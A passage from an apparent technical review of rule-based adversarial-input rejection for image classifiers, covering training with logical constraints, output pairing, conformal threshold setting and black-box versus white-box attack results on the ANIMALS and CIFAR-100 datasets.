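Training with the rules lowered the violation score in every case. For FT on ANIMALS it fell from 0.375 to 0.090. For TL on PASCAL-Part it fell from 2.73 to 1.74, and to 0.74 with the larger λ. Scores cannot be compared between collections because each has its own rules and weights.

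Even without the rules, FT scored only 0.375 on ANIMALS, where the maximum is 27. The network had learned most of the relationships from its few labels, so the check can work on a classifier trained without the rules.

The gains in classification were smaller. Every +C model did better than the same network trained without the rules, but some differences, such as 98.3% against 98.6% on ANIMALS, are too small to mean much because repeated runs varied by up to one percentage point. The largest gain in F1 was for FT on CIFAR-100, from 59.3% to 64.0%, though accuracy on the main classes rose only from 60.5% to 61.6%. This may be because F1 counts a class only when its score passes 0.5, while accuracy depends only on which main class scores highest. The heavily weighted "exactly one" rule may have raised the scores of many correct classes above 0.5 when those scores were already the highest.

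The +CC models show that outputs can become more consistent and less accurate at the same time. On PASCAL-Part, TL+CC had less than half the violation score of TL+C, but its F1 on the main classes was 69.5%, compared with 75.9% for TL+C and 73.8% without the rules. When λ is large, predicting a wrong label can lower the training loss if it keeps the outputs consistent.

On ANIMALS, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 lowered TL's violation score only from 0.21 to 0.20, while FT+C reached 0.09 with λ at 0.01. This suggests that the fixed image features limited how much TL's score could fall.

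### Pairing

The training objective penalizes rule violations only on the training images, so it doesn't require the outputs to obey the rules elsewhere. The rejection method depends on this. Melacci and colleagues expect the violation score to be low where real images lie and higher in the surrounding space.

They use the word pairing for the condition in which this difference disappears. To define it, they take a set L of training images and a set H of inputs spread evenly through the region around the real data. They then compare the average violation scores:

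ζ = | average violation score on H − average violation score on L |

The outputs are strongly paired if ζ is close to zero. For example, if the averages are 0.09 on L and 0.10 on H, the score is almost useless for telling whether an input is unusual. If the average on H is 2 instead, a threshold can separate many of the inputs.

Pairing can arise because the class scores are computed from the same image features. In the TL models, each raw score is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant. Suppose "cat" and "animal" both start with a raw score of −1, and an attack changes the features so that the raw score for "cat" rises by 3, which gives a final score of 0.88. If the two classes use similar weights, the raw score for "animal" might rise by 2.7, which gives a final score of 0.85, and the penalty for "every cat is an animal" is only 0.14. If their weights have little in common, the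 raw score for "animal" might rise by only 0.3, which gives a final score of 0.33 and a penalty of 0.59.

The designer wants the classifier's outputs to satisfy "every cat is an animal" on real photographs and violate it on altered ones. But a network that has learned the relationship well may also apply it to altered photographs, because they differ so little from the originals. The training objective penalizes violations on real images but has no term that encourages them elsewhere. Melacci and colleagues propose adding adversarial training in future work to make violations stronger away from the real data.

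Sigmoid outputs limit pairing because they have no built-in dependence on each other. The "at least one" rule also limits pairing if training produces tight class boundaries, so that the network assigns a class only to inputs close to real examples of it. An altered image that falls between the classes then has no label, which breaks the rule. Melacci and colleagues describe such boundaries as an ideal case and expect looser ones in practice.

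CIFAR-100 is an example of strong pairing between classes and their groups. Melacci and colleagues found that successful attacks often produced a wrong main class together with a high score for the group matching that class. These predictions were consistent with the rules, which only link each main class to its group. An attack that turns a beaver into an otter doesn't have to change the group, since both are aquatic mammals. The rules for the other two datasets link classes in more varied ways, and detection was better on average.

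A large ζ does not guarantee protection, because ζ compares averages over evenly spread inputs, while an attacker searches for inputs that fool the classifier. The outputs may break the rules in most of the surrounding region and still obey them in a few places that an attack can reach. Melacci and colleagues found that one strong attack on ANIMALS reached such places without using the rules. They also say that pairing is hard to assess before training, so a designer may have to train the classifier before testing it.

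### Why hard constraints would remove the signal

Some systems make violations impossible with hard constraints, which force the final outputs to obey the rules for every input. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) describes a module that sits on top of any network that scores the classes and adjusts the scores so that they always satisfy the rules. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022), a survey, describes two other designs. MultiPlexNet builds the constraints into the output layer, and NESTER passes the network's outputs through a separate program that enforces them.

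A simple way to enforce "every cat is an animal" is to replace the "animal" score with the higher of the "cat" and "animal" scores, but this can remove the evidence that an input was altered. Suppose an altered motorbike scores 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "animal". The correction raises the "animal" score to 0.90, which lowers the penalty from 0.81 to 0.09, the same as for a real cat that scores 0.90 on both.

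*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2019) gives an example in which a hard constraint causes a second mistake. A system reads two handwritten digits, each from 1 to 4, and must give digits that add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4. The first image is clear, with a probability of 0.9 for "1" and 0.1 for "2". The second is nearly unreadable, so the four digits have almost equal probabilities, with "4" slightly ahead.

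Before any attack, both systems read the digits correctly, but the constraint raises the joint probability of the right answer from about 0.23 to about 0.9. The attacker then alters only the first image, which swaps its two probabilities so that "2" gets 0.9. Without the constraint, the system reads 2 and 4. One digit is wrong, and the sum of 6 reveals the error. With the constraint, the system has to choose a pair that adds up to 5. The pair 2 and 3 has a weight of about 0.9 × 0.25, and the true pair has about 0.1 × 0.25, so the system answers 2 and 3 with a probability of about 0.9, which makes both digits wrong but the sum correct.

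Teso calls this a toy example, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. But the design itself removes the signal, because a check on outputs that always obey the rules can never find a violation. Melacci and colleagues cite Teso's paper when they discuss hard constraints, and they expect soft constraints to produce weaker pairing.

A designer could instead check the scores before the correction. This would work only if those scores were reliable for ordinary images, which training may not ensure. If the upper module always supplies "animal" for a cat, the lower network has less need to learn that label.

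### When training with the rules weakened detection

On PASCAL-Part, the check worked better on models trained without the rules, although it also helped those trained with them. This is surprising because PASCAL-Part seems to be the dataset where training with the rules should help detection most. TL, which was trained without them, had an average violation score of 2.73 on unaltered photographs, so one extra contradiction, which adds at most 1 for most rules, could easily be missed amid the ordinary variation.

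Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts of objects, and say that false positives harmed the training of the models that used the rules. The cushion example above shows how this could happen. Suppose the network wrongly gives a high score to "handlebar" in an unlabelled photograph of a dog. Under the rule, a handlebar must belong to a bicycle or a motorbike. Training can satisfy the rule by lowering the score for "handlebar", but also by raising the score for "bicycle", which makes the mistake consistent with the rule. If this happens often, the network learns to make consistent mistakes, which the check cannot detect.

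The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. Harm to training did not always show up in results on ordinary images. TL+CC had a lower F1 on the main classes than TL, but FT+C had a higher one than FT, 75.0% against 70.4%. A designer who chose between FT and FT+C by these results would have picked FT+C, on which the check worked less well. Melacci and colleagues saw a similar advantage for the model trained without rules when they deliberately made some of the ANIMALS rules false.

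It therefore makes sense to train the classifier both with and without the rules and compare how well the violation score separates ordinary inputs from altered ones. If it often gets the auxiliary classes wrong, it may be better to use the rules only to check its outputs.

### Hidden auxiliary classes

Many products give only one answer per image, such as a species name. They can still use the method if the classifier also predicts auxiliary classes that users never see. A system for ANIMALS would show the user "zebra" and hide its scores for "hoofs", "mammal" and "black stripes". The check uses both the visible and hidden scores. Melacci and colleagues tested this arrangement on ANIMALS and CIFAR-100, where each image has exactly one main class.

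An attacker who sees only the species has no direct evidence that the hidden classes exist. Standard attacks on single-label classifiers change the visible answer and do not account for the hidden scores. The hidden scores may still change with the visible answer if the outputs are strongly paired.

The check requires no extra training for an ordinary multi-label classifier, which has to learn all the classes anyway. In a single-label product, the hidden classes exist only to support the check and the rule-based training, so Melacci and colleagues count learning them as extra work required for rejection.

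The extra computation can be small. ResNet50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, so each added class needs 2,049 weights, including the bias. The 26 auxiliary classes of ANIMALS add about 53,000 weights to a network with roughly 25 million. Labelling may take much more work, depending on the classes. In CIFAR-100, every class belongs to one fixed group, so a program can fill in the group labels. But the visible parts of an object differ between photographs, so someone has to mark them.

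A designer can also leave the original classifier unchanged and train separate networks for the auxiliary information. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, did this to detect inputs unlike the training data. One of their example rules is that a stop sign must be red and octagonal, so separate networks identify colour and shape. They also learned each rule's weight from ordinary data, so breaking a rule that ordinary inputs usually satisfy raises the out-of-distribution score more.

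With separate networks, an attack that changes the sign classifier's answer may not change the colour network's answer to match. But Kirchheim and Ortmeier designed their method for unfamiliar inputs rather than deliberate attacks, and attacks often transfer from one network to another. Each extra network also needs training and has to run on every input.

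## Setting the rejection threshold

The system rejects an input when its violation score exceeds the rejection threshold, τ, which the designer has to set. A score of 0.5 means little by itself, because the scale depends on the number of rules, their wording and their weights. The designer therefore starts with a tolerable false rejection rate and works out τ from it.

### From a false rejection rate to a threshold

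The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the violation scores of a set of legitimate inputs that played no part in training.
2. Choose the share of legitimate inputs that the system may refuse.
3. Set τ so that this share of the scores lies above it.

Suppose ten legitimate photographs score 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 1.40. With a limit of 10%, τ is 0.60, and the system rejects only the last photograph.

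Melacci and colleagues also allowed 10%. They used the scores of their validation images because training with the rules lowers the scores of the training images. A threshold based on the training scores would be too low and would reject too many new legitimate images.

The scores depend only on the classifier's outputs, so the images need no labels. A company could use last month's customer photographs, as long as they contain no attacks. If 5% of the photographs are attacks and the attacks score highest, a threshold that rejects 10% of the whole set rejects only about 5% of the legitimate photographs. The system then raises fewer false alarms than the designer allowed but misses more attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination often has this effect in practice.

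Deleting every high-scoring photograph from the set would also remove unusual but legitimate ones, which would lower τ and raise the false rejection rate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection* proposes having people check a small number of the most suspicious inputs, for example 50, and removing only the confirmed outliers.

### The conformal threshold

The simple procedure underestimates the false rejection rate when there are few scores. In the example with ten photographs, the score of a new legitimate photograph is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.60 if it takes one of the top two places, so the average false rejection rate is 2/11, or about 18%, instead of the 10% the designer asked for.

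Conformal inference, a family of statistical methods based on such rankings, corrects this by counting the new input. With n held-out scores and a limit of α, τ is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

For ten photographs and a limit of 10%, k is 10, so τ rises to 1.40. The ANIMALS validation set has 1,244 images, and 1,245 × 0.9 is 1,120.5, so τ is the 1,121st smallest score. The system rejects a new legitimate image only if its score is among the 124 highest of the 1,245 scores, which has a probability of 9.96%. The correction hardly matters with this many images, since the simple procedure would choose the 1,120th smallest score.

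The argument does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the classifier is. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026), which applies the same ranking argument to compressed networks, notes that the bound still holds if some scores are equal. The actual rate may then be further below the limit.

A lower limit requires more scores, because the formula gives a usable threshold only if k is no larger than n. A limit of 10% requires at least 9 scores, 1% at least 99, and 0.1% at least 999.

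### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to new legitimate inputs from the same source as the held-out ones. It does not indicate how many attacks the system will catch. The designer must also fix the classifier, the rules and the weights before scoring the held-out inputs.

Melacci and colleagues used the same validation images to set the threshold and to decide when to stop training, keeping the version of the network with the highest F1 on those images. The conformal proof therefore doesn't strictly cover their threshold. The effect is probably small, because they selected for F1 rather than for a low violation score. A designer can avoid the problem by setting aside about a thousand more unlabelled images for the threshold alone.

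The bound is also an average over all the held-out sets that the designer might have drawn, so the true rate of false rejections for any one set can exceed it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines how much this matters. If the scores have no ties, the true rate for a given held-out set follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) × α, rounded down. For the ANIMALS validation set, ℓ is 124. About 95% of held-out sets of this size would give a true rate between 8.4% and 11.7%, and slightly under half would give a rate above 10%.

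A smaller held-out set makes the true rate more likely to exceed the limit by a wide margin. With 100 held-out inputs and a limit of 10%, Bates and colleagues find a non-negligible chance that the true rate exceeds 15%. With 1,600 inputs, even a rate above 12% is very unlikely. The relative spread of the true rate shrinks with the square root of n × α, where n is the number of held-out inputs and α is the limit, so a limit of 1% needs ten times as many inputs as a limit of 10% for the same relative precision.

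A cautious designer can choose a higher threshold. To be 90% sure that the true rate is at most 10%, the designer of the ANIMALS system would take roughly the 1,134th smallest score instead of the 1,121st. The system would then catch somewhat fewer attacks.

### The cost on clean images

Rejecting legitimate images lowers accuracy. The table shows main-class accuracy on unaltered test images, counting every rejection as an error. These figures come from a separate experiment by Melacci and colleagues, so the accuracies without rejection differ by up to 2.7 points from those given earlier for the same models.

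| Model | ANIMALS, no rejection (%) | ANIMALS, with rejection (%) | CIFAR-100, no rejection (%) | CIFAR-100, with rejection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL | 99.0 | 91.8 | 51.0 | 48.1 |
| TL+C | 99.3 | 92.3 | 52.9 | 49.4 |
| TL+CC | 99.3 | 92.7 | 50.5 | 46.1 |
| FT | 98.6 | 92.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 |
| FT+C | 99.1 | 93.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 |

On ANIMALS, TL lost 7.2 points of accuracy and FT lost 5.9. Refusing an image that TL would have misclassified does not change its accuracy, and TL misclassified only 1.0% of the images. TL must therefore have refused between 7.2% and 8.2% of them, less than the 10% allowed. It would have classified at least 88% of the refused images correctly.

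The losses are smaller on CIFAR-100, at 2.9 points for TL and 2.0 for FT, largely because the classifiers already made so many mistakes. If TL rejected 10% of the images, about 71% of those would be ones it had misclassified, compared with 49% of all images, so the violation score would be detecting ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. For TL+CC the figures would be 56% and 49.5%, so its rejections would catch mistakes little better than random ones would. This would fit the earlier concern that training with the rules can make mistakes more consistent.

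The protection provided by a 10% false rejection rate varies by dataset. Legitimate CIFAR-100 images have higher violation scores than legitimate ANIMALS images, so the same limit leads to a higher threshold τ. Melacci and colleagues give this as the main reason the system generally rejected fewer attacks on CIFAR-100. Sotgiu also used 10% for neural rejection, although in the comparison with the rules, neural rejection reduced accuracy on clean images less.

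### Trying other thresholds

Melacci and colleagues also tested how sensitive the results were to τ. They multiplied their chosen threshold by each of eleven powers of ten, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, and applied the resulting thresholds to FT and FT+C on ANIMALS with a perturbation budget of 0.5. For each threshold, they measured the false rejection rate on clean images and the accuracy on attacked images, where they counted a rejection as correct.

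When τ was too low, the system often rejected clean images. Sigmoid outputs never reach exactly 0 or 1, so even a very good prediction has a small violation score, and a threshold close to zero rejects almost every image. When τ was too high, altered images passed the check, so rejection no longer improved accuracy. The violation score on ANIMALS cannot exceed 27, so a threshold above 27 rejects nothing.

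Melacci and colleagues judged their original threshold a suitable trade-off. The test supports this only roughly, because each threshold tested differs from the next by a factor of ten. It rules out extreme values but can't show whether a false rejection rate of 5% would have been better than 10%. Accuracy on attacked images can't determine the best threshold by itself either, since a system that refuses every input would get a perfect score.

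### When attacks are rare

A false rejection rate of 10% may sound acceptable until one counts the alarms. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 10 are attacks. It catches 90% of the attacks and refuses 10% of the other inputs:

| | Inputs | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Legitimate inputs | 99,990 | 9,999 | 89,991 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,008 | 89,992 |

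Only about one in 1,100 refused inputs is an attack. If 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs were attacks, the same system would refuse 9,000 attacks and 9,000 legitimate inputs. The probability that a refused input is an attack therefore depends on how common attacks are, which the designer usually doesn't know and the attacker can change.

To get as many true alarms as false ones with only 10 attacks, the system would have to refuse no more than 9 of the 99,990 legitimate inputs while still catching 9 attacks. That is a false rejection rate of 0.009%. Setting a threshold for that rate with the conformal formula would require more than 11,000 held-out inputs. The higher threshold would probably also let more attacks through.

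Bates and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate when each alarm leads to costly work, such as a manual review of a bank transaction. This rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Their method first gives each input a p-value, which for violation scores is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

Refusing every input with a p-value of at most 0.1 is the same as using the conformal threshold for 10%. To limit false discoveries in a batch of m inputs, the system instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most i × α / m, and refuses all inputs up to and including that position.

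The p-values in a batch depend on one another because the system computes them all from the same held-out set. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) identifies this dependence as the main difficulty. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the average false discovery rate below α.

Even with this guarantee, the procedure can miss rare attacks. With the 1,244 ANIMALS validation images, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,245. In a batch of 100,000 with α at 10%, the procedure would refuse nothing unless at least 804 inputs scored higher than every validation image, or enough inputs had slightly higher p-values. Ten attacks would go unnoticed however extreme their scores were. The procedure also needs a whole batch, whereas many classifiers must answer each input immediately. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents nonconform, a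 software package for such methods.

### What should happen after a refusal

Since most refusals may be false alarms, the system shouldn't treat a refused input as proof of an attack. In the example above, blocking the account behind each refused input would lock out 9,999 legitimate users and stop at most 9 attackers.

Asking for another photograph takes little effort and often solves the problem if the first one was dark or blurred. But it also gives an attacker another try, and the attacker learns from each response whether the last change kept the violation score below τ. The designer can limit the number of attempts and leave both the score and which rule was broken out of the error message.

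The system can also send refused inputs to a person. At 30 seconds each, the 10,008 refusals in the example would take about 83 hours to review. Because the changes to an altered picture are too small to mislead a person, the reviewer would usually label it correctly but may not notice that it was an attack. The system should therefore store the original file, the class scores and the penalties for each rule, so that a security team can look for patterns later.

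In some applications, rejecting an input is harmful. A driver-assistance system that rejects an image of a road sign must still control the car. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system may try to trigger rejections, which is easier than causing a wrong answer that is consistent with the domain knowledge. The designer needs a safe fallback for these cases, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor.

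### One threshold or one for each rule

A single threshold on the total violation score can miss a serious contradiction. Suppose legitimate images usually score between 1 and 3 because many rules contribute small penalties, and the threshold τ is 3.5. An altered image that scores 0.9 on "every cat is an animal" and 1.2 on the other rules has a total of 2.1 and passes. If the penalty for that rule is almost never above 0.1 on legitimate images, a separate threshold for it would catch the attack.

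Melacci and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each rule when the designer knows how important each one is, with lower thresholds for the more important rules. A reviewer could then also see which rule caused the rejection. But separate thresholds can miss an image that breaks many rules slightly, which a threshold on the total violation would catch.

Giving each rule its own threshold adds false alarms. ANIMALS has 18 rules, counting the "exactly one" and "at least one" rules. If each rule had a false rejection rate of 10%, and violations of different rules were independent, the system would reject 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, of legitimate images. The real figure would be lower because the rules overlap. For example, if the classifier misses "mammal", that one error can break both "hair implies mammal" and "milk implies mammal".

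Dividing the allowance among the rules keeps the total at or below 10% even when the rules overlap. An equal split gives each of the 18 rules 0.56%, which sets its threshold at the 1,239th smallest of the 1,244 validation penalties. Only five validation images have penalties above it, so each threshold depends heavily on chance. The designer could give important rules a larger share.

The designer can avoid dividing the allowance by combining the penalties differently. The designer uses one set of legitimate images to find a high but normal penalty for each rule, then divides each new penalty by that value. The largest ratio is the input's score, and the designer uses a second set of legitimate images to set a single conformal threshold for it. One serious violation can then trigger a refusal, while the overall false rejection rate stays at 10%. Melacci and colleagues plan to train a model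 that uses the penalties for the individual rules to decide whether to reject an input.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A limit of 10% is a convention that doesn't depend on how harmful a wrong answer is, though one may be a minor nuisance in a photo album and a disaster in a hospital. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived in 1957 for character recognition, sets the threshold based on how harmful errors and rejections are.

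Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs E and a refusal costs R. If the probability that the answer is wrong is p, accepting it has an expected cost of p × E. Refusing it costs R whatever the true label is. Refusal is therefore cheaper when

p > R / E.

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the system should refuse whenever the probability of error is above 5%. If a refusal is at least as bad as a wrong answer, the system should never refuse.

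The violation score can't take the place of p in this formula. It can exceed 1, and even a value below 1 is not a probability of error. The hesitant motorbike described earlier has a violation score of 0.708 although its labels are correct. To use Chow's rule, the designer has to calibrate the score, which means measuring how often the classifier is wrong at each level of it. An invented set of 10,000 labelled inputs shows how:

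| Violation score | Inputs | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1,200 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Above 1 | 200 | 80 | 40% |

With R at 1 and E at 20, the limit is 5%, so τ is 0.5. The system refuses 800 inputs and accepts 116 wrong answers, for a total cost of 3,120. The total would be 5,120 if the system accepted everything, 3,720 with τ at 1, and 3,600 with τ at 0.2.

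Unlike the quantile method, this calibration requires correct labels. It also holds only if the mix of inputs stays similar to the one used for calibration. If the 10,000 inputs contain no attacks, the table gives the rate of ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can produce far more wrong answers at the same violation score. Adding simulated attacks helps only if the designer can guess how common real ones will be and what form they will take. Calibration also can't separate inputs with equal scores, such as the coherent fake cat and the clean motorbike.

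We can still judge a threshold by comparing the harm from a successful attack with the harm from false refusals. In the example with 10 attacks among 100,000 inputs, the system refuses 1,111 legitimate inputs for each attack it stops. Leaving aside the ordinary mistakes it also prevents, the threshold is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than 1,111 false refusals.

### Changing inputs and unequal refusal rates

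A threshold can become outdated even if the network and the rules stay the same. A new camera, a change of season or a class that the rules don't cover can raise the violation scores of legitimate inputs. The conformal bound then no longer applies, because the new inputs don't come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Retraining the network or editing the rules also changes the scores, so the designer has to set τ again.

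The refusal rate can give early warning that something has changed. If the threshold was set using 1,244 images and a 10% limit on refusals, the next 1,000 legitimate inputs should usually produce 75 to 125 refusals. If there are 150, something has probably changed, but it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether the cause is a new camera or a wave of attacks. Checking which rules the inputs break, and looking at a sample of the inputs, may help identify the cause.

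More formal tests for change can raise too many false alarms, because all the new inputs are compared with the same held-out set. Bates and colleagues show that this happens with Fisher's test, a standard way of combining many p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. When the false alarm rate is meant to be at most 5% and a large batch is three times the size of the held-out set, the actual rate is about 20.5%.

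If the system updates τ automatically from recent inputs, an attacker could raise it by sending many inputs with high violation scores, and then get later attacks through. Someone should check the recent inputs before the system uses them to set a new threshold.

An acceptable average rejection rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of photographs are taken in daylight and the system rejects 6% of them, but it rejects 46% of those taken at night. The overall rate is 10%, yet the system is of little use at night. This could easily happen with the product t-norm, which penalises uncertainty about dark pictures. Rejection rates can also differ between classes because some have stricter rules than others. In PASCAL-Part, for example, the rules for TV monitors are stricter than those for people.

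The designer should therefore measure false rejections separately for each important group. If the system can tell which group an input belongs to, each group can have its own conformal threshold, which brings its average false rejection rate down to 10% or less. This requires enough held-out inputs from every group. The higher threshold for night photographs would also make attacks on them easier, and an attacker might darken a picture so that the higher threshold applies. Training the classifier on more night photographs takes longer, but it can reduce false rejections without raising the threshold.

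## Testing against attackers who do and do not know the rules

The threshold limits how many legitimate inputs the system refuses, but to measure how many attacks get through, the designer has to attack the system. Melacci and colleagues did this for the 2021 version of their paper, using their own attack on multi-label classifiers and four existing attacks on single-label ones. With one important exception, the check caught most attacks when the attacker had no access to the target model. When the attacker had full access and used the rules, between 39% and 61% of the altered ANIMALS images produced a wrong answer that passed the check, depending on the classifier.

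### An attack for several labels

The obvious way to attack a single-label classifier is to make it choose a wrong class. When a classifier can assign several labels, the attacker has more options. For example, an attacker could alter a picture of a motorbike so that the classifier drops the label "motorbike" or "vehicle", adds "cat" or "animal", or makes several of these errors at once.

The multi-label knowledge-driven attack (MKA) of Melacci and colleagues starts with the easiest changes. It works on the correct class with the lowest score and the wrong class with the highest score. These two are nearest their decision boundaries, where a label switches on or off. The attack alters the image in small steps to reduce this number:

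raw score of the weakest correct class − raw score of the strongest wrong class + α × violation score

The total change must stay within the perturbation budget ε, measured in the L2 norm.

The clean motorbike from the earlier example has raw scores of about 2.9 for "motorbike", 3.5 for "vehicle", −3.5 for "animal" and −3.9 for "cat". MKA starts with "motorbike" and "animal", and the first two terms add up to 6.4. A cap, κ, stops the attack from using its whole budget on one pair of classes. If κ is 2, the attack gains nothing more by lowering the raw score for "motorbike" below −2 (an output of 0.12), so it moves on to "vehicle".

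MKA uses raw scores because sigmoid outputs hardly change near 0 and 1. At a raw score of 6, for example, changing the score by 0.1 moves the output by only about 0.0002, which gives the attack little guidance.

The number α controls whether the attack takes the rules into account. If α is 0, contradictions have no effect on the attack. If α is positive, each contradiction raises the number that the attack is designed to reduce, so the attack tends to produce wrong labels that agree with each other.

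Melacci and colleagues aimed the attack only at the main classes. On ANIMALS, an attack with α = 0 therefore targets the predicted species and changes the predicted traits only as a side effect. The rules should help most in this situation.

### The black-box and white-box tests

For the black-box test, the researchers trained a substitute network with the same architecture as the target on a different sample of the data. They ran MKA against the substitute with α at 0 and no cap, to make the errors as confident as possible. They then gave the altered images to the target.

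The attacker in the white-box test knows the network's weights, the rules and the weight of each rule. The test used MKA against the target itself and included the violation score. On ANIMALS, α was 0.1 and κ was 2.

The main comparison on ANIMALS uses a small budget of 0.5. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for ResNet50, by 0.007, as in the panda example, gives an L2 change of about 2.7, more than five times the budget. Melacci and colleagues note that the white-box attack always gets past the check if the budget is large enough.

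### From albatross to ostrich

Melacci and colleagues show both attacks on one photograph of an albatross, with a budget of 1. In the black-box case, the classifier's answer gradually changes from "albatross" to "ostrich". The violation score rises above τ and stays there, so the system rejects the image. In the white-box case, the answer also changes to "ostrich" and the violation score rises at first, but the attack then brings the score back below τ, so the system accepts the wrong answer. The changes to the photograph are practically invisible in both cases.

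The rise and fall are easier to understand from the "exactly one species" rule, which has a weight of 10. The table uses invented scores and assumes that the other five species score practically zero:

| Stage | Albatross | Ostrich | Contribution of the rule to the violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Halfway | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| Both scores at the cap | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.2 |
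| Confident error | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.2 |

An attack that moves gradually from one species to another has to pass through intermediate outputs with high violation scores. At first this has little effect on MKA, because α is only 0.1, so a violation score of 5.6 adds 0.56 to the objective that MKA minimizes. Once the two raw scores reach their caps, MKA can reduce the objective further only by lowering the violation score. One way to do that is to make the classifier more confident in its wrong answer.

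The penalty also depends on the traits. For example, one rule is that a bird that flies well is an albatross. If "bird" stays at 0.97 and "good flier" at 0.95 while "albatross" falls to 0.01, this rule adds a penalty of 0.91. Lowering "good flier" to 0.1 reduces the penalty to about 0.10. A white-box attacker therefore has a reason to lower "good flier" that a black-box attacker lacks.

### Results on ANIMALS

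The table shows accuracy on altered images, with a budget of 0.5. Melacci and colleagues counted every refused altered image as correct, so 100% minus the accuracy with the check is the share of images that the system accepted and got wrong. The "errors caught" columns, calculated from these figures, give the share of wrong answers that the check removed, assuming that the accuracies with and without the check come from the same altered images.

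| Model | Black-box, no check (%) | Black-box, with check (%) | Errors caught (%) | White-box, no check (%) | White-box, with check (%) | Errors caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL | 45.3 | 85.6 | 74 | 25.0 | 49.8 | 33 |
| TL+C | 47.7 | 91.2 | 83 | 25.0 | 56.8 | 42 |
| TL+CC | 48.0 | 93.4 | 87 | 24.5 | 57.5 | 44 |
| FT | 51.2 | 88.9 | 77 | 25.6 | 39.3 | 18 |
| FT+C | 76.7 | 98.3 | 93 | 31.7 | 60.7 | 42 |

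Against the black-box attack, the check caught at least 74% of the errors for every model. For FT+C, only 1.7% of the altered images produced an error that the check missed. Against the white-box attack, the share of errors caught fell by about half or more.

On ANIMALS, training with the rules made the check more effective. In the white-box test, the check caught 18% of FT's errors and 42% of the errors of FT+C, the network trained with the rules. Even without the check, FT+C was 25.5 points more accurate than FT in the black-box test, but only 6.1 points more accurate in the white-box test. Part of the black-box advantage may come from the attacker's lack of access to the rules. If the researchers trained the substitute network without the rules, it resembled FT more than FT+C, and attacks tend to transfer better between similar networks.

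An attacker who can submit several images has a better chance than the black-box figures suggest. For TL, 14.4% of the altered images were misclassified and passed the check. If five attempts on the same photograph were independent, at least one would succeed 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual rate could be quite different. The operator of a public service should still test repeated attempts as well as single ones.

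The check did much worse on CIFAR-100, where the budget was 0.03. It raised TL's accuracy from 23.1% to 27.6% in the black-box test and from 21.9% to 26.9% in the white-box test. It raised FT+C's accuracy from 51.6% to 60.2% in the black-box test and from 31.4% to 37.6% in the white-box test.

Refusing 10% of all images at random would catch 10% of the errors. On CIFAR-100, the rule check's threshold was set to refuse 10% of legitimate validation images. The check caught between 3% and 9% of the white-box errors, depending on the model, so it was no better than chance against this attack. In the black-box test, it caught between 6% and 18%. The strong pairing between classes and their groups explains much of these results.

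### Why very confident errors got through

The other four attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard collection for testing single-label classifiers. These attacks make the classifier give the wrong species, but they don't account for the hidden traits or the rules.

- APGD-CE raises the classifier's error on the correct species as far as it can, adjusting its step size along the way.
- APGD-T uses a similar search to steer the answer towards a chosen wrong species.
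- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into a chosen wrong species.
- Square tries out changes and observes the scores, without using gradients.

The table gives the results for TL on ANIMALS:

| Attack | Black-box, no check (%) | Black-box, with check (%) | White-box, no check (%) | White-box, with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | 45.3 | 85.6 | 25.0 | 49.8 |
| APGD-CE | 29.4 | 53.7 | 17.5 | 43.3 |
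| APGD-T | 29.1 | 98.4 | 14.9 | 97.0 |
| FAB-T | 83.1 | 99.9 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Square | 98.4 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 100.0 |

APGD-CE and APGD-T fooled the classifier about equally often in the black-box test. The check caught 98% of the errors that APGD-T caused but only 34% of those that APGD-CE caused.

Melacci and colleagues explain that APGD-CE produces very confident errors in regions where the outputs obey the rules about as well as they do on real images. In their plot of the altered images for TL+C, many of the APGD-CE images had a very large classification error and a low violation score. No attack in the plot produced images with a moderate classification error and a low violation score, which suggests that it is hard to make the classifier somewhat wrong without breaking the rules. They also saw no visible difference between the most confidently wrong APGD-CE images and those with the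 most contradictory outputs.

The weight of the "exactly one" rule may be part of the reason. In the albatross example, this rule added 5.6 to the violation score for a tie between two species but only 0.2 for a confident error. If the other species score practically zero, a tie adds at least 5.6 whatever the two tied scores are, while legitimate images averaged 0.58 for TL. FAB-T stops just past the boundary, where two species have nearly equal scores, and the check caught essentially all its errors.

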